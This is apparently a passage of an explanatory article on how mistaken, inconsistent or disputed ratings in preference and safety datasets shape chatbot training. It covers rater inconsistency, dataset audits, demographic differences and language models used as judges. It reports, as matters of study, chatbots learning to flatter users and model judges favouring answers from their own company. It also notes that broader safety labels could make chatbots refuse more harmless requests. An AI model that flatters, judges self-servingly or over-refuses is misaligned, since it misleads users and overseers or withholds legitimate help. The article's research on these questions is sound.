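Training adjusts the scores until the formula predicts the marks as well as it can. Suppose both answers start with a score of 0, so P is 50%, and one training step moves each score by 0.2. A mark for A raises its score to 0.2 and lowers B's to −0.2, so P rises to 60%. A mistaken mark for B does the reverse. P falls to 40%, and B, which praises the user, now scores higher than A, which warns them. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

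Over many similar comparisons, the gap between the scores approaches ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is the share of marks for the warning. The gap is 2.2 in the warning's favour if q is 90%, but −0.4 if q is 40%, in which case the chatbot learns to praise. Scattered mistakes therefore reduce the better answer's lead, and mistakes that most annotators share give the worse answer the higher score.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. Others have annotators label individual answers as safe or unsafe, then train a classifier on those labels. The classifier can filter a chatbot's answers or score them during training.

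### Raters who contradict themselves

Most agreement figures compare ratings from different people, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared each person's ratings of similar items. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training described above.) They used two datasets with scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of nearly identical items. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, they differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs of similar requests.

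One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to one request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The reactor ratings are more worrying, because a developer would want every such request marked as harmful, while there is no sensible score for a greeting.

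When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half had rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and the researchers conclude that inconsistency makes labels more permissive. Part of this difference may arise because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so a filter for consistency will tend to keep strict raters. The study also judged consistency on only seven pairs of similar requests, and nobody has yet shown that filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

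### Audits of public preference data

The largest recent audit covers HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic published in 2022 that records crowd workers' choices between chatbot answers. The dataset has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) used software to find pairs whose labels fitted badly with those of similar conversations. They then showed a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, each suspect pair next to the similar pair that contradicted it most, and asked which label was wrong.

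Among the 5% of training pairs that looked most suspicious, Gemini marked 32% of the labels as wrong. It marked 15% as wrong in a random sample of 1,490 training pairs and 18% in a random sample of test pairs.

No person relabelled anything, so these figures depend on how strict Gemini was. Song and colleagues also gave the suspicious test pairs to two other models, from Meta and Anthropic, and all three models gave the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs. Gemini had marked 191 test labels as wrong. At least one of the other models agreed on 118 of these, and both agreed on 38.

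*RLTHF* (2025) reversed a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels, wherever a reward model disagreed with the human choice. A chatbot trained on the resulting labels improved more than one trained on the originals. The reversals therefore probably corrected more labels than they spoiled, but this doesn't show that a quarter of the original labels were wrong.

Some labels that look wrong are correct answers to the question annotators were given. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a language model to check the answers in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons. The model classified 82% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF as safe. PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators had marked the safer of two answers, which could still be harmful. In HH-RLHF, a rejected answer may just have been less helpful. Only 12% of the 92,840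 pairs had the safe preferred answer and unsafe rejected answer that the researchers wanted.

This also complicates the Google audit, whose "safety inversions" include cases where annotators preferred a harmful instruction to a refusal. If Anthropic asked which answer was more helpful, some of those annotators did what they were asked. The fault would then lie with whoever later treated "preferred" as "safe".

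Other cases are plainly mistakes. The raters in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) marked a chatbot's factual replies as correct, incorrect or abstained. Many replies only asked the user for missing information, which the rules counted as abstaining, but the raters had mostly marked them incorrect. The researchers reviewed 468 replies with AI help and recoded 247. Two raters had both labelled 19 of these replies, and they agreed on the wrong label every time.

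### The same 350 conversations, rated by 104 people

Most safety datasets have three to five ratings per conversation, too few to distinguish a minority view from a mistake. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings for each conversation, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters judged the chatbot's last answer on 16 questions about issues such as direct harm, bias and misinformation, and a "yes" to any question marked the answer as unsafe.

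The researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. They removed 19 for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 each rated the same 350 conversations.

About 60% of the individual ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A safety expert had also labelled each conversation, and other experts had checked the label. The crowd's majority disagreed with the expert label on 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse was true on 4%. These experts also wrote guidelines for raters, so the gap reflects differences in knowledge of the company's rules as well as in skill at spotting harm.

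In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to work out why the raters disagreed. They fitted a small set of rules to each person's ratings, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject", and compared these with rules fitted to the expert labels.

Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written, although the question was about the chatbot's answer. Better instructions or training should reduce this mistake. Other raters objected when the chatbot dodged an offensive remark instead of challenging it, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called such answers safe, but the policy was unclear, so the developer would have to decide whether they count as safe.

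In a few cases, ratings differed by demographic group. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by ice, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. Raters with a college education called this unsafe, and those with a high-school education or less called it safe.

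The method has two weaknesses. It used ratings from all 123 people, including the 19 whose work Aroyo and colleagues had rejected, so carelessness may account for some of the patterns. It also treats every conversation as safe until a rule marks it unsafe. It can therefore help explain why raters were stricter than the experts, but not why the crowd rated as safe so many answers that the experts thought unsafe, which makes up most of the disagreement.

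### How much a rater's background explains

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which Ghafouri and colleagues later reused, gives a better idea of how much raters' backgrounds matter. In the study, 100 people on Prolific rated the same 150 requests, chosen to include many borderline ones. Harm ratings were higher among people who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more often, and lower among more educated, male and liberal raters. Race and ethnicity had no significant effect alone, though they slightly changed how heavily people weighed harm to children.

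Together, these traits and some psychological measures explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27%. Li and colleagues note that traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation lay between requests.

Groups differ on average, but a rater's age, sex or politics is a weak guide to how that person will judge a particular request. To capture the range of opinion, a requester needs many raters per item rather than one from each group, and that is expensive.

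A majority vote hides the range of opinion even when the requester has paid for many ratings. If 104 people split 53 to 51, the item gets the same label as one on which all 104 agreed. With small panels, the label of a disputed item also depends on which raters happen to be chosen. If 40% of people would call an answer unsafe, a random panel of five will label it unsafe 32% of the time. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES had identifiable concerns that the overall majority outvoted. These concerns were clearest in the groups with fewer raters.

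### One standard or the spread of views

The case for enforcing one standard is that a chatbot has to give each user one answer, and a company that promises not to help with fraud needs every annotator to recognise fraud in the same way. Annotators who label the user's words instead of the chatbot's answer are making a mistake, not expressing a different view of safety. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used this approach for a large preference dataset, with annotators following set guidelines for each item instead of their personal taste.

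The strongest evidence on the other side comes from specialists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared eight-factor scoring guide to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means that ratings differ only because the answers differ. Researchers often treat 0.40 as the minimum. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where developers most need dependable labels, and highest on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

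Carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the psychiatrists' ratings differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described coherent but incompatible approaches: putting immediate safety first, keeping the person talking, and emphasising cultural background. If one psychiatrist gives 5 to an answer that sends the user straight to a crisis line, and another gives it 1 for ending the conversation, the average is 3, a mediocre score that neither of them would give. A chatbot trained on such averages might learn a bland compromise that all three psychiatrists would reject.

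Three psychiatrists are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would split. But the result is not surprising, because psychiatrists also disagree about real patients. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the American diagnostic manual in which agreement between clinicians (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

Keeping every view also has drawbacks. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the outvoted groups' rules to the majority's, so that an answer counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This would catch more harm but also raise more false alarms, and a chatbot trained on the resulting labels would probably refuse more harmless requests. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a requester should first check whether raters repeat their answers. Requesters don't need to preserve a rating as a minority view if it changes with the wording of the question.

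A developer can enforce one label and still store the individual votes, so a later user could see which labels were close calls. Storing the votes costs almost nothing once the annotators have cast them.

### Long, confident and flattering answers

Features that have little to do with quality can sway raters who compare answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists length and confidence among the common sources of error in preference data, because longer answers look more helpful and raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one.

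The evidence is more mixed than the list suggests. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites findings that language models used as judges favour long answers more than people do, and that reward models favour them too. Invented references and elaborate formatting sway both people and models. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a comparison in which models, but not people, marked down answers that expressed uncertainty. Replacing human raters with models to avoid a bias towards long, confident answers may therefore make that bias worse.

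Researchers have studied flattery more directly. They call a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users sycophancy, and a common explanation is that human raters reward it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three preference datasets, using a language model to score how far each answer agreed with the user. On 299 test examples, the model's classification of whether agreement was inappropriate had matched the majority of three human raters 92% of the time.

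| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers imagining themselves as the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, but ties were the most common result everywhere. Much of this preference was reasonable because it appeared when the user was right, so the cases in which the user was wrong are more informative. When users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in HH-RLHF, but favoured the less agreeable one by 2 in Community Alignment.

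Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say chatbots learn to flatter because people like flattery. Who does the rating and what the requester asks them both seem to matter. But the datasets also contain different conversations, so comparing them can't separate the effects of raters, questions and conversations. A modest preference for agreement when the user is right could still lead a reward model to give agreement higher scores in general.

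Raters also miss factual errors that take effort to check. Song and colleagues examined answers with the top mark for helpfulness in HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. They picked out 70 that seemed out of place among other top answers and closely resembled a low-rated answer. Gemini flagged 18 of them as sharing the low-rated answer's flaws, which included invented citations and wrong dates, compared with four in a random group of 70. They suggest that raters reward fluent, tidy answers, which is plausible, but they didn't observe the raters at work.

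Researchers know less about how reliably lay raters judge content that requires expertise. In DICES, a majority of the crowd accepted many answers that safety specialists rejected, but those specialists were not doctors or lawyers. The psychiatrists' results suggest that hiring raters from the relevant profession reduces ignorance of the subject but does not make them agree on one correct label.

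### What faulty labels do to a trained model

Correcting labels has had small measured effects. Song and colleagues trained a model on HH-RLHF as published, and again after reversing or deleting the training labels that Gemini had marked as wrong. Agreement with the original test labels rose from 68.5% to 69.0%. They trained each version from scratch only once, but they also repeated the last fifth of training five times for each version, starting from the same partly trained model with different random seeds. The corrected data again gave better results.

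The gain was small partly because the model had not learned many of the bad labels even before the repair. After training on the unrepaired data, it agreed with the recorded choice in only 41% of the training pairs that Gemini had marked as wrong, compared with 71% of the clean pairs. Most similar pairs contradicted the bad labels and outweighed them. As with image models, this protection fails when a mistake is common among similar items.

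The evidence on flattery is less direct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites studies in which some kinds of sycophancy grew stronger after preference training, but notes that researchers had not yet fully traced how biased comparisons lead to a flattering chatbot.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used software to turn values such as empathy and social harmony into marking criteria, then trained a small chatbot with a model judging its answers against them. The chatbot agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasised a value than when they played it down. The researchers had chosen 20 values for this test, out of 3,602, because they seemed likely to favour flattery. With values picked at random, emphasis sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Developers who replace annotators with a model still have to write instructions,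 and kindly worded ones can reward inappropriate agreement.

### Crowds, experts and language models as safety raters

In some comparisons, models look like good substitutes for human raters. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two models and three people rated 80 samples of chatbots' reasoning and answers. Models and people agreed on whether a sample was unsafe with a kappa of 0.71 for reasoning and 0.74 for final answers. The models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another.

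*MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model with two mental-health experts on about 90 counselling replies. They gave the same verdict on 78% to 87% of the replies, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were fairly good at recognising explicit harms such as violence, but generally poor at judging advice in regulated fields such as finance.

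Automated safety judges also disagree with one another. Three judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) had pairwise kappas between 0.47 and 0.66, and one flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) combined seven judges, whose overall agreement was about 0.23. The paper notes that these differences were systematic. Some judges check whether an answer complied with a harmful request, while others check whether it fits a list of harmful categories. A chatbot's safety score can therefore change a good deal with the choice of judge.

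General models that all answer the same question have the opposite problem: they tend to be wrong together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far judges' errors coincide. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five smaller models, each asked in two different ways, served as ten judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5. Three leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.60 on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, so together they counted as about 1.4. Coming from different companies did not make them independent.

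On those pairs, the three models matched the dataset's label 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote matched it 68% of the time. The same models averaged 92% on a general test of answer quality.

Hossain and colleagues treated the dataset's labels as correct, so low accuracy on the safety pairs doesn't prove that the models judged badly. If three models all reject a wrong label, they are scored as making the same error. Many PKU-SafeRLHF pairs also seem to require judging which of two harmful answers is less bad, which people may find as hard as the models do. To find out whether the labels or the models were right, someone would have to relabel the disputed pairs without seeing the original labels or the models' choices.

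Models used as judges have biases that crowds don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model judge overrates weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. According to studies cited in *CARE* (2026), model judges also give too much credit for citations, numbers and a confident tone, even when these are irrelevant.

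Models are cheaper than crowd workers, and using them spares people from reading distressing material, which workers sometimes encounter without warning. Models can also help find suspect labels. But *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which used models throughout, did not get satisfactory results from fully automatic selection and relied heavily on human annotators. Going back to a crowd platform doesn't guarantee purely human judgments either, since some workers may be consulting the same models.

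### What outsiders can't check

To separate mistakes from differences of opinion, a researcher needs the instructions given to raters, an ID for each rater and some items that the same person rated twice. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms partly because more widely used preference datasets lack repeated ratings. Without repeated ratings, researchers can't tell whether a rater who preferred a harmful answer would do so again.

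A review cited by Jafari and colleagues found that most of the major papers on training from human feedback reported no annotator agreement figures when describing their methods. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that language-processing papers often leave out how researchers settled disagreements. According to Qian and colleagues, platforms typically don't disclose how many of these sensitive tasks they host, so outsiders can't estimate the size of the workforce.

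Mixing datasets makes a label's origin even harder to trace. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a training mixture of 115,396 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, 26,874 from PKU-SafeRLHF, votes from Reddit and 340,025 samples labelled by GPT-4. These sources used different raters and different questions, but a reward model trained on the mixture treats "more helpful", "safer" and "more popular on Reddit" as the same kind of preference. Someone who finds an odd habit in the resulting chatbot may be unable to tell which raters' labels caused it.

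All of these audits used public data. Outsiders can't run them on the private comparisons that leading developers buy from annotation companies, so they don't know whether those labels are better.
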